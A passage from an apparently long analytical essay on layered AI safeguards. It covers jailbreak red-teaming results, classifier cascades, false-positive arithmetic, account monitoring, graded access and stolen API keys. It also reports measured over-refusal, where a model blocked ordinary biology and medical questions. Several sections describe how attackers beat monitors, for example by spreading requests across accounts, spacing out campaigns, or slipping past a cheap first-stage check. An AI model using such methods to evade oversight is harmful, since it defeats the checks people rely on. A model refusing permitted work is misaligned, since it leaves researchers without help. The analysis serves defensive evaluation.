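Unlike a customer, the attacker could read the model's internal probabilities while searching, and it had exact details of the safeguards it faced. In other respects the test was easier on the defence than real use would be. Each attack was a single prompt rather than a long conversation, and it used only one method, whereas a person could switch between many. The grader probably also missed some successful attacks. One of the researchers read 618 of the answers without seeing the grades and counted 494 as harmful, compared with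 the grader's 402. Most of those answers were hard for the grader to judge, so the gap over the whole experiment would be smaller.

The warnings about measurement depend much less on the model. A developer who tests a commercial stack with one kind of attack can still overrate the layer that resists it, and testing the layers separately can still give the wrong figure for the whole stack. McKenzie and colleagues found that an attack designed for layered systems succeeded against their own stack of open models in 71% of cases, while conventional attacks succeeded in none.

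The correlation method works poorly on a stack that stops nearly every attack, because there are too few failures to show whether the layers fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed regard this as an open problem. Llama-2 was already too resistant for most of the comparisons to work. People who test commercial stacks therefore tend to measure how long a skilled team takes to break in.

### Hours of expert work

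AISI has done much of this testing. The time it needs depends partly on what the developer lets it see. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, versions of the models with the guardrails removed, internal policy guidance, and access to its safety monitoring models. Anthropic also gave AISI access to its models and classifiers. Most attackers have none of this, so an equally skilled outsider would probably need longer than AISI does.

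With this kind of access, the UK AI Security Institute found dozens of vulnerabilities in its biosecurity tests with the two companies, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. The developers learn about the problems before most attackers do, but finding so many also suggests that a stack can pass its developer's own tests and still have many weaknesses.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of harmful request. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours in the time it took to find a universal jailbreak. Every system the institute had tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

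That progress is uneven even within one product. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the head of the institute's red team described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A single figure for how hard the model is to jailbreak would hide this roughly 30-fold difference. He attributed the improvement in safeguards to developers' effort, not to more capable models. A developer that builds extra classifiers for biology strengthens its defences there, but requests about other subjects may face little more than refusal training.

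In 2026 the institute tested the safeguards against cyber misuse on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many turns. Digital Today reports that this took about six hours. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

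Six hours is a much smaller obstacle for a criminal group than for someone acting on impulse. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the same red team sending thousands of automated prompts to another, unnamed system before the system gave instructions for a lethal mixture. On a live service, that many prompts from one account would give the developer many chances to detect the attack. Automation may also reduce the need for experts. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

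### The tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's system card for Astra reports several tests that are easy to confuse, because they cover different parts of the stack.

The most impressive figures in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) are for the model alone, with the production safeguards switched off. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On one set of biological jailbreaks, the share rose from 5.8% to 97.3%. But these sets are fixed, and OpenAI built them from prompts designed to beat its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training. Prompts developed against Astra itself would be a harder test.

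OpenAI scored its tests with adaptive attackers more strictly. If an attacker gets ten attempts, the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. This is the right way to score a defence against someone who can keep trying. Astra, again tested without the production safeguards, did better than earlier models.

SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested a version of Astra with safeguards in place on a fixed set of biological requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also answered fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99% for the older model. The answers it gave to the remaining one in six or so requests that it should have refused were not necessarily all dangerous, since SecureBio had noted in its earlier assessment that such answers vary considerably in risk.

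Four private red-teaming organisations ran the most relevant tests of the whole stack. They used a special testing connection that showed which stage had blocked each attempt. To count, a jailbreak had to unlock help that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then checked how much of its ability the jailbroken model kept. None of the four found a jailbreak that met the criteria.

OpenAI's own testers did find new jailbreaks, some of which obtained help with developing exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. Unlike customers, these testers could read the model's reasoning and the internal policies behind its safeguards. The company added protections against these jailbreaks and says it is continuing to test them. One measured part of its automated search used about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, or roughly 23 years on a single chip. This counts only the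 computing used by the model under attack, not the attacker's.

The outside result is good evidence that Astra's stack resists skilled people with limited inside knowledge. The internal result shows that people who could see more of the system still found ways through. It is harder to judge how much more resistant Astra is than GPT-5.5. The institute spent six hours, but the system card doesn't state how many hours the four organisations spent, and finding nothing in a week would mean much less than finding nothing in six months.

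## Making a stack strict enough and still usable

A developer can always make a stack stricter by adding a layer or lowering a threshold. The seven-layer research stack that stopped nearly every attack also refused almost all of one set of harmless prompts, and few people would pay for a model like that. False positives usually limit the number of layers in a commercial stack more than computing costs do.

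### How false alarms add up

Suppose that a stack has five layers under the veto rule, and that each wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests. If each layer flags a different 1%, the stack blocks 5% of them. If the layers flag requests independently, it blocks slightly fewer, because some requests trigger more than one layer:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049

or 4.9%. If all five flag the same 1%, the stack blocks only 1%. Overlap between layers is therefore harmful when they miss attacks but useful when they raise false alarms. The ideal second layer would repeat the first one's false alarms and share none of its misses. Karne's monitors mostly flagged different harmless messages, which is why stacking them at a fixed false positive rate gained so little.

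A developer who will accept a false positive rate of 0.05% for the whole stack can allow each of the five layers only 0.01% if the layers flag different harmless requests. Each layer then needs a higher threshold than it would alone, so it misses more attacks. At some point, the extra misses outweigh the benefit of adding another layer.

A stack that stops just 0.05% of requests still stops 5,000 a day if it receives ten million. If 100 of the ten million are harmful and the stack catches 99 of them, about 98% of the requests it stops are legitimate. Assuming one request per person, a developer who banned every user after a single block would ban about 50 innocent people for each guilty one.

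The false alarms don't fall evenly on users either. Someone who wants help with a wedding speech will hardly ever trigger a classifier for biological weapons. If 1% of the ten million requests concern biology and all 5,000 false alarms are among them, the false positive rate for biology is 5%. A biologist who sends 20 such requests a day would have an average of one blocked per day, while the developer could truthfully report an overall rate of 0.05%.

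Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence of this unevenness. They matched their probe and external classifiers on ordinary conversations, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

### Veto, average and cascade

The way a developer combines two checks matters as much as how good they are. Suppose that a cheap check misses 2% of harmful requests and flags 5% of legitimate ones, while an expensive check misses 10% and flags 0.5%. The cheap check costs 1 unit of computing per request and the expensive one costs 100. If their errors are independent, the results are:

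| Arrangement | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Computing per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive check alone | 10% | 0.5% | 100 |
| Both checks, either can block | 0.2% | 5.5% | 101 |
| Cascade, cheap check first | 11.8% | 0.025% | about 6 |

A harmful request gets through the cascade if either check misses it, whereas under the veto rule both must miss it. This is because a request that the cheap check misses never reaches the expensive one. Putting the cheap check in front therefore didn't add a barrier, and it raised the miss rate from 10% to 11.8%.

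The developer gains a much smaller computing bill and far fewer false alarms. Since the cascade blocks only 0.025% of legitimate requests, the developer can accept some more false alarms and lower the expensive check's threshold to catch more attacks. But no change to the expensive check can reduce the cascade's miss rate below 2%, because attacks that the cheap check misses never reach the expensive one.

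The 0.025% figure is optimistic, since a harmless question about a toxin may well trigger both checks. But with these thresholds, the cascade cannot block more legitimate requests than the more compute-intensive check would alone.

A developer can also average the two scores. Suppose one request scores 0.9 on the first check and 0.1 on the second, while another scores 0.7 on both. A veto with a threshold of 0.8 blocks the first request and allows the second. An average with a threshold of 0.6 does the reverse. Averaging therefore works well when the checks raise different false alarms but both find attacks at least somewhat suspicious. However, an attacker who can push one score very low may cancel out an alarm from the other check, which cannot happen under a veto.

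Anthropic has used all three methods in successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic described two versions in January 2025. The first was a prototype based on a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, none of them got answers to all ten that were at least half as detailed as an unrestricted model's.

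One reported attack seemed at first to have succeeded, but the attacker benefited from a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged it. A stack can therefore fail even when its classifiers work correctly.

The prototype was robust partly because its designers accepted a refusal rate much too high for a product. For the second version, they used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a new set of rules about chemical weapons. This version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. On real customer traffic, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

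At ten million requests a day, 0.38% is 38,000 extra refusals. Cunningham and colleagues later wrote that these two drawbacks had made the system less practical to deploy.

### Four systems compared

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared a rebuilt version of the old system with three newer ones:

- The last-generation system has separate classifiers for the input and the output, and either can block.
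- The exchange classifier is a single model that reads the request and the response together while the protected model is writing.
- The two-stage cascade uses a small exchange classifier to screen all traffic and sends about 10% of it to a classifier roughly three times as large.
- The production system uses a probe to screen all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to an external classifier, then combines the two scores.

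Red-teamers tried to get each system to answer eight forbidden questions about the same four kinds of weapon, for maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. A *high-risk vulnerability* was an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each at least half as good as an undefended model's. Language models graded the answers against a checklist for each question.

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Refusals on production traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries |
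|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The exchange classifier halved the vulnerability rate but used 50% more compute. The cascade kept that robustness and cut compute by a factor of 5.4. Only part of that reduction came from the cascade design, because an updated classifier and more efficient software would have cut compute by a factor of three on their own.

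The next saving came from the probe. In the two-stage cascade, the small classifier costs about a third as much per request as the large one, but it reads everything. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per request, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

so the small classifier accounts for about 77% of the total. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small external classifier would need about 8 billion. With a probe in front and only 5.5% of traffic going to the large classifier, the average cost falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of what it was. This matches the reduction that they report. Anthropic estimates that the production system would add about 1% to the computing cost of running Claude Opus 4.

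The production system does not leave the decision to the external classifier alone. For the exchanges that the probe escalates, it calculates

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

where each z is a score before conversion to a probability. A score of 0 means 50%, and higher scores mean that harm is more likely. Suppose that the probe gives a score of 3 (about 95%) and the classifier gives −1 (about 27%). The combined score is 1.2, or about 77%. If the threshold were 50%, the system would stop the answer, although the classifier alone would have let it through. In an ordinary cascade, the classifier would have overruled the probe.

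The external classifier still checks only the exchanges that the probe escalates. But the probe keeps scoring while the model writes, so it can escalate an exchange that began with an innocent-looking request once a harmful answer starts to appear. To avoid the classifier, an attacker has to keep the probe's score low for the whole exchange.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. However, the rebuilt last-generation system refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the fairer comparison gives a drop of about a third. Differences in thresholds, classifiers or traffic could explain the gap between the two versions of the old system. The production system also refused slightly more than the two systems before it. These rates include any harmful requests that were blocked, so the share of requests wrongly blocked was probably a little lower.

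### What the red-teaming supports

The vulnerability rates are based on small counts. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries against the previous-generation system, two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, five in 569,000 against the cascade, and one in 198,000 against the production system. Testing of the production system took an estimated 1,736 hours. The one vulnerability took 30 hours to find and was not a universal jailbreak.

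If the production system were no more robust than the last generation, 198,000 queries would turn up about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. If it were only as robust as the two-stage cascade, they would turn up 1.7 on average, and one or none about half the time. The results therefore suggest that the production system is more robust than the last generation, but they cannot show that it is more robust than the cascade. Similar robustness at an eighth of the cost would still be a considerable improvement.

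These calculations treat every query as an independent attempt, which real attacks are not. Anthropic also changed the conditions for the last two systems by replacing four of the eight questions, giving participants sample questions with marking criteria, and paying more for universal jailbreaks. Most of these changes probably helped the attackers, which makes the newer systems' results more impressive. The four systems also protected different models, although Cunningham and colleagues think this mattered little for the two they discuss.

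All of these are the developer's own tests in a single domain. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The absence of a universal jailbreak in the production system's 1,736-hour campaign is therefore weaker evidence than the campaign's length suggests. In January 2026, Anthropic said only that nobody had yet found one for the production system.

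Cunningham and colleagues used GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, to measure how much evading classifiers worsens a model's answers. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two methods of evading the last-generation classifiers. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the first method left the model only slightly better than chance, while the second preserved about half of its advantage over guessing. The test is an imperfect measure of how useful the model would be for a long harmful project, where one mistake can ruin several later steps.

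### Blocking almost all of biology

Refusing one request in 2,000 is tolerable for most users. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company was much stricter about biology when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, intentionally blocking almost all biology queries. It judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that this could be catastrophic. Refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months, even for people with no interest in biology.

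Anthropic softened the effect of false alarms with a fallback, in which a less capable model answers the requests that a classifier flags. Each false alarm then disrupts the user less, though there are just as many of them. Someone who asks about a blood test still gets an answer, but someone who needs the strongest model for cancer research may not get a good enough one.

Biologists and doctors were among those who complained. In June, Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist, objected that the safeguards blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The biologist feared that governments would require similar restrictions on every new model. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected complaints from July, after Anthropic restored access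 to the model following a US export control order. Derya Unutmaz, a doctor, posted a screenshot in which Fable 5 apparently refused to list the top unanswered questions in cancer research.

Screenshots show that such refusals happened but not how often. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, measured the problem in July, before Anthropic loosened the safeguards. They gave Fable 5, two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 the same medical questions and counted refusals separately from wrong answers. Fable 5 refused:

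- 17.4% of MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam
- 20.0% of PubMedQA, which asks about the findings of biomedical papers
- 12.4% of the text questions in MedXpertQA, which tests specialist knowledge
- 99.4% of RareBench, which asks for possible diagnoses from a patient's symptoms

None of the other three models refused more than 0.4% of any of these sets.

The refused questions weren't especially difficult. Fable 5 did not correctly answer 258 MedQA questions, mostly because it refused, and all three other models answered 215 of those correctly. Questions from the exam's first stage, which covers basic science, made up 92% of the refusals but 45% of the questions that Fable 5 answered. We would expect this pattern from a classifier that reacts to a question's subject rather than to what someone could do with the answer.

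Rewording the prompt did little to reduce refusals. Okonkwo and colleagues removed the statement in the original RareBench prompt that the model was assisting a specialist physician, and just asked for the likely diagnoses. Fable 5 still refused 90.7% of the cases it had refused before.

The fallback did not seem to work in these tests either. In all 1,945 refusals, the API listed Fable 5 as the model that handled the request, and most of the refusals examined contained no text. A developer who built a medical product on the API in the same way would have had nothing to show the user in those cases.

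Each question got only one attempt, so the exact rates might change if the test were repeated. The test also could not show which safeguard caused the refusals. But chance cannot explain a difference between 99.4% and zero on more than 1,100 cases.

### A better classifier or a looser one

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a change that had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company had rewritten the rules behind the classifier to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now help with lab results, symptoms, coursework and much clinical work. It still passed virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, so it was not yet usable for professional biology research, as Anthropic acknowledged. The company also deliberately kept a safety margin, which blocked some requests that were very likely harmless.

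An 85% fall could mean that the classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, or that it is flagging fewer of both. Working out which requires the miss rate before and after the change. Anthropic reported only that the new classifier still "generally" triggered on harmful and dual-use research (research that could be used for good or harm).

The September release of Fable 5.1 raises a similar problem for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported about 60% fewer interventions by the cyber safeguards in an average session of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. But part of the reduction came from a policy change, because Anthropic now allows customers to use the model to find software vulnerabilities. Some requests that the safeguards correctly blocked under the old policy are now allowed, so interventions would have fallen even if the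 classifier had not improved.

Anthropic had three outside organisations test these cyber safeguards. Two attacked them, and the third, Gray Swan, ran automated tests. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. This is some reassurance that the looser policy did not create a serious weakness, although a less severe jailbreak can still be useful to an attacker.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, offer a way to separate better judgement from a looser threshold. They work at a company called Applied Scientific Intelligence, and they tested 19 models on 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The three requests in a set ask for the same kind of work on different proteins. One protein is benign, one comes from a more dangerous organism, and one is a toxin or comes from an organism under strict control. Each model gets the score

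J = share of dual-use requests refused − share of benign requests refused

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or refuses nothing, and 0.8 if it refuses 90% of the dual-use requests and 10% of the benign ones.

Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, but they were a poor guide to how well a model distinguished the requests. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions of Opus without refusing more of the dual-use requests, so its extra refusals fell on less dangerous work.

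High scores do not necessarily mean good decisions, because the dual-use requests also had legitimate purposes. One asked for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which might be useful in a treatment, so a biologist could reasonably count that refusal as another false positive. Weidener and colleagues therefore also tested 15 explicitly harmful requests. Grok 4.20, GPT-5.5 and all four Claude models refused these every time, while three other models almost never did. Grok's results suggest that a model can refuse plainly harmful requests without blocking most benign research.

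*BioTIER* (2026), which compares 52 models, similarly concludes that stronger refusals in high-risk areas of biology "need not come at a cost of over-refusal" of biology in general. Most models answered the large majority of harmless questions, but most also gave substantive answers to some of the dangerous ones.

There is less evidence about security researchers. AI Productivity's *Opus 4.7 Classifiers Are Silently Terminating Biology and Cybersecurity Conversations* reports that classifiers around Opus 4.7 ended some of their conversations without explanation. This is much weaker evidence than a controlled test, and it can't be used to estimate how common the problem was. Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities suggests that the earlier restrictions had blocked useful defensive work. The new safeguards still send penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's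 permission) to less capable models.

Sometimes nobody can say whether a block was a mistake. *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* (Tom's Guide, September 2026) reported on one such case. The block was a false positive if the researchers were working on a vaccine and a success if they were working on a weapon. The text of a request may be identical in both cases, so a better text classifier cannot distinguish them.

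A developer can instead vet users, as OpenAI does through trusted access. OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Vetting lets the developer keep a strict threshold for the public without applying it to every biologist. However, this programme is open only to selected institutions, so researchers elsewhere still face the public threshold.

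## Monitoring, access limits and response when a filter fails

A jailbreak changes the wording of a request, but not who is asking or what else the account has asked for. This suggests that the most independent layers in a stack are those that don't rely on judging a single request.

The argument works well for identity checks but less well for monitoring, because a monitor often gets its information from the filters. If it only counts the guard classifier's alarms over a month, it also misses any disguise that never triggers the classifier. A monitor is more independent if it also uses evidence that the disguise doesn't affect, such as a retailer's account suddenly working through a list of foreign ministries.

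### Two hundred chances to notice

Suppose an attacker needs 200 harmful answers, and a monitor has a 2% chance of flagging each request. As a filter, this monitor would be almost worthless, since it misses 98% of what it should catch. But the chance that it misses all 200 requests is

0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

so the chance of at least one flag is about 98%. By the 35th request it is already better than even. Repetition helps an attacker who needs only one success, but it exposes one who needs 200.

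This assumes that each request has an independent 2% chance of being flagged. Suppose instead that half of all attackers use methods that the monitor flags 4% of the time, and the other half use methods that it never flags. The average is still 2%, but the monitor catches only about half of the attackers and never catches the rest, however many requests they send.

Legitimate customers send hundreds of requests too. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of their requests, about 18% of customers who send 200 requests will get at least one flag. An operator who waits for three flags before acting will act against only about 0.1% of these customers and still catch about 76% of attackers. But if one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, reviewers will see about 15 innocent accounts for every attacker's account. Operators should therefore review an account after three flags rather than ban it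 automatically.

Counting flags works only if the operator knows which requests come from the same attacker. An attacker who spreads the 200 requests over 20 accounts sends ten from each, and the chance that any account collects three flags is under 2%. If the operator can link the accounts, perhaps through a shared payment card or list of targets, the chance of three flags across all of them goes back up to 76%.

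The operator also has to act in time. Someone who sends all 200 requests in an afternoon will have finished before a reviewer arrives the next morning. A ban hinders an attacker only as much as a new account is hard to get. An operator who closes an account at every flag will close about four over the 200 requests. Replacing them is a nuisance if a new account needs only an email address, but a serious obstacle if it needs a verified company.

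Monitoring does catch people in practice. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse that its automated safeguards and investigators had identified. The miss rate is unknown because nobody knows how many accounts escaped notice. From its analysis of the banned accounts, Anthropic concluded that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones in how they orchestrate their work, not in their technical skill. This supports looking beyond single requests.

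### Patterns in data that the customer keeps

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September threat report, describes a campaign in which Chinese-speaking operators targeted roughly fifty organisations. A lead AI agent divided reconnaissance and other work among many subagents, and the operators saved target lists and stolen credentials so that each session could resume where an earlier one had stopped. A filter that checked one subagent's request would have covered only a small part of the job. Anthropic chose the report's cases because they were notable, so they are evidence of what attackers can do but not of how often they do it.

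Finding a pattern across requests requires storing them. This conflicts with *zero data retention*, in which the developer screens prompts and responses and then discards them. Many banks, law firms and other regulated businesses want zero data retention because strict rules govern who may see their data. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would keep all customer data from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days. According to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, the company expected the policy to be unpopular, and customers did object.

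Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which the company announced in September and opened as a public beta on 23 November. EFS keeps the stored data in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. According to Metz, the customer must still keep prompts and responses for 30 days, and the cloud service occasionally uses Anthropic's software to run 15-minute scans for signs of a sophisticated attack. The scans check for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities, and for signs that somebody has stolen the customer's credentials.

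When the software detects a possible threat, it creates a record that Anthropic calls a Safety Case. (The term normally means a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.) Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that the record contains no prompts or responses, but lists details such as the category of harm and the identifiers of the suspicious transcripts. The customer's security team then investigates. Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot open the conversations.

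Having the customer investigate helps because Anthropic cannot easily tell whether a bank's employee had permission to attack one of the bank's own servers, but the bank can ask. The disadvantage is that the bank has to pay people to investigate. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) makes this point about the alert queue, and adds that Anthropic had not disclosed how long a stretch of traffic the software examines at once. If the stretch is short, an attacker can hide a campaign by spacing it out.

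The 30-day storage period limits that stretch, at least for the text of conversations. But someone who tried to avoid detection by sending no more than ten of the 200 requests in any 30 days would need about 20 months to send them all.

Responding is harder if the customer is the attacker. An alert is useful to a company with one dishonest employee, but if the company is a front for criminals, the alert warns the criminals. Anthropic would at least know from its own alert that something was wrong, but it would have to decide what to do without reading the conversation.

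*Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) leaves the review of alerts to the customer and suggests assigning a team that can respond within seven calendar days. A team that takes the full seven days could interrupt a month-long campaign but would be too late to stop one that lasts an afternoon.

The privacy protection is also narrower than the phrase "zero data retention" suggests. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that it covers requests sent through the Messages API but does not automatically extend to uploaded files, batch results or the stored sessions of Anthropic's managed agents. The new arrangement excludes individual subscribers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* says that the June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use the most capable models.

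OpenAI also offers zero data retention to eligible customers. It is testing private inference, which would hide prompts and responses from the company while its machines process them. If private inference becomes common, monitoring across requests will presumably have to run inside the protected environment, as EFS does in the customer's cloud. Anthropic's announcement gives no miss rate for EFS, so it is too early to say how much detection customers give up by keeping their data.

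### One model with two sets of safeguards

Monitoring discovers misuse after a user has started. Graded access decides in advance how much help each user can get.

In September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, whose safeguards pass some requests, such as those to write exploits, to a less capable model. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and is available only to users vetted through one of two verification programmes, for cyber defenders and for life scientists. So far, only a set of US organisations has access to Mythos. The life sciences programme keeps all the safeguards unrelated to professional research.

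Because the two products are the same model, comparing them shows roughly how much the public safeguards reduce performance. Anthropic reports that on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Less capable models completed the cybersecurity and biology tasks that Fable's safeguards intercepted, which probably explains much of the gap.

OpenAI's equivalent for cybersecurity is called Daybreak. In August 2026, the company divided it into two tiers, as described in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue is for verified defensive work, and Daybreak Red extends to authorised offensive testing, such as breaking into a client's network with permission. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been experiencing high refusal rates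 from the leading models. OpenAI sets different safeguards for each combination of model and tier, including these:

| Model | General public | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
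| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

The exception lets a Blue user get fewer refusals from Astra if their organisation has Red approval. So loosening the safeguards on Astra, the more capable model, requires more evidence than loosening them on GPT-5.6 Sol. This is sensible, since a mistake in vetting does more damage when the model can do more.

Graded access lets a developer keep strict filters for the public, but approved users face weaker defences. A developer who relaxes the filters for a security company relies more on the identity check and on nobody else gaining access to the account.

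This reliance grows as the programme adds members. If each approved organisation has a 1% chance per year of losing control of its account, a programme with ten members will probably have no thefts in a given year, while one with 1,000 members will have about ten on average.

### When the attacker has somebody else's key

Customers who use a model through an API identify themselves with a key, a secret string that their software sends with each request. Anyone who copies the key can send requests as that customer. According to Anthropic, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026 using only stolen keys, and rotated between keys to blend in with the rightful owners' requests.

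A stolen key causes a correlated failure of the two layers that looked most independent. It passes the identity check and gives the attacker the account history of a trusted customer. Anthropic lists the cover this history provides as one of three things attackers gain from stolen AI credentials, along with resale value and free computing.

More thorough identity checks don't completely solve the problem. Another group in the threat report used automation to get past identity verification on exchanges and online marketplaces, and stockpiled the resulting accounts. It also sometimes tricked real people into completing a genuine check, then took over their verified sessions. The group was evading those platforms' checks, not Anthropic's, but AI developers who verify users face the same kind of criminal.

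Monitoring can help reveal a stolen key because a thief rarely behaves like the owner. A retailer's software might send thousands of questions about stock levels every day, so requests about a government's email servers would look odd from that account, though they would be ordinary from a security company. Anthropic says that credential theft is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour, and gives this as one of its reasons for keeping data. Under EFS, the alert goes to the company whose key was stolen, and its staff can probably recognise that the work isn't theirs.

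That reply is weakest for the accounts that matter most. Approved security companies send requests about breaking into servers, so a thief using one of their keys would stand out less. Anthropic reports that criminals have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. One group tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that other groups would fail too.

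Graded access limits what a thief can do with an ordinary stolen key. Someone who steals a retailer's key is still bound by the retailer's safeguards and has to find a jailbreak for anything they block.

### Finding a jailbreak and fixing it

When somebody reports a jailbreak, the developer first has to reproduce it and work out what else it unlocks. The developer may then take a temporary measure, such as lowering the classifier threshold for that kind of request, while it retrains the classifier. It then has to check that the new version stops variations of the attack without blocking harmless requests. If it has stored traffic, it can also search for people who used the jailbreak before anyone reported it.

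The time taken to discover a jailbreak often matters more than the time taken to fix it. Suppose people use a jailbreak 50 times a day, and the developer discovers it after 20 days and fixes it two days later, after 1,100 uses. Fixing it in one day would have prevented 50 of those uses, while discovering it after 10 days would have prevented 500. A developer that fixes jailbreaks on the day it discovers them may therefore still have a slow response overall.

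The threat report gives some timings for how long misuse lasted, but none for how long repairs took. A member of the ShinyHunters criminal group used one stolen AI key for roughly three weeks. But one of the group's breaches went from first access to bulk theft within hours, and another went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Banning the account afterwards would have been too late for those victims, though it might have protected later ones.

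Fixes can also cause problems for legitimate customers, so developers sometimes introduce them gradually. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic blocked a publicly documented technique for extracting the model's reasoning, which people use in *distillation*, the copying of a model's abilities by training another model on its output. The block applies only to API accounts created on or after the release date, because applying it to everyone would have disrupted some customers' software. Existing accounts will come under the same restriction with future models, but until then they are more valuable to thieves than new accounts.

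Attackers can also study a fix. A Russian espionage group in the threat report had AI agents watch for security products detecting its malware. When one did, the agents modified the malware and tried again until it went undetected. The group was evading ordinary security software, not Claude's safeguards, but nothing obvious prevents attackers from using the same method against a retrained classifier. Each fix would then work for less time than the last unless monitoring also caught the repeated testing.

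Successful attack methods also spread. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that every class of attacker it had investigated, including lone individuals, worked the same way. A developer who tolerates a jailbreak because only a government could have found it may have less than a year before other attackers can find it too.

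### Outside the developer's machines

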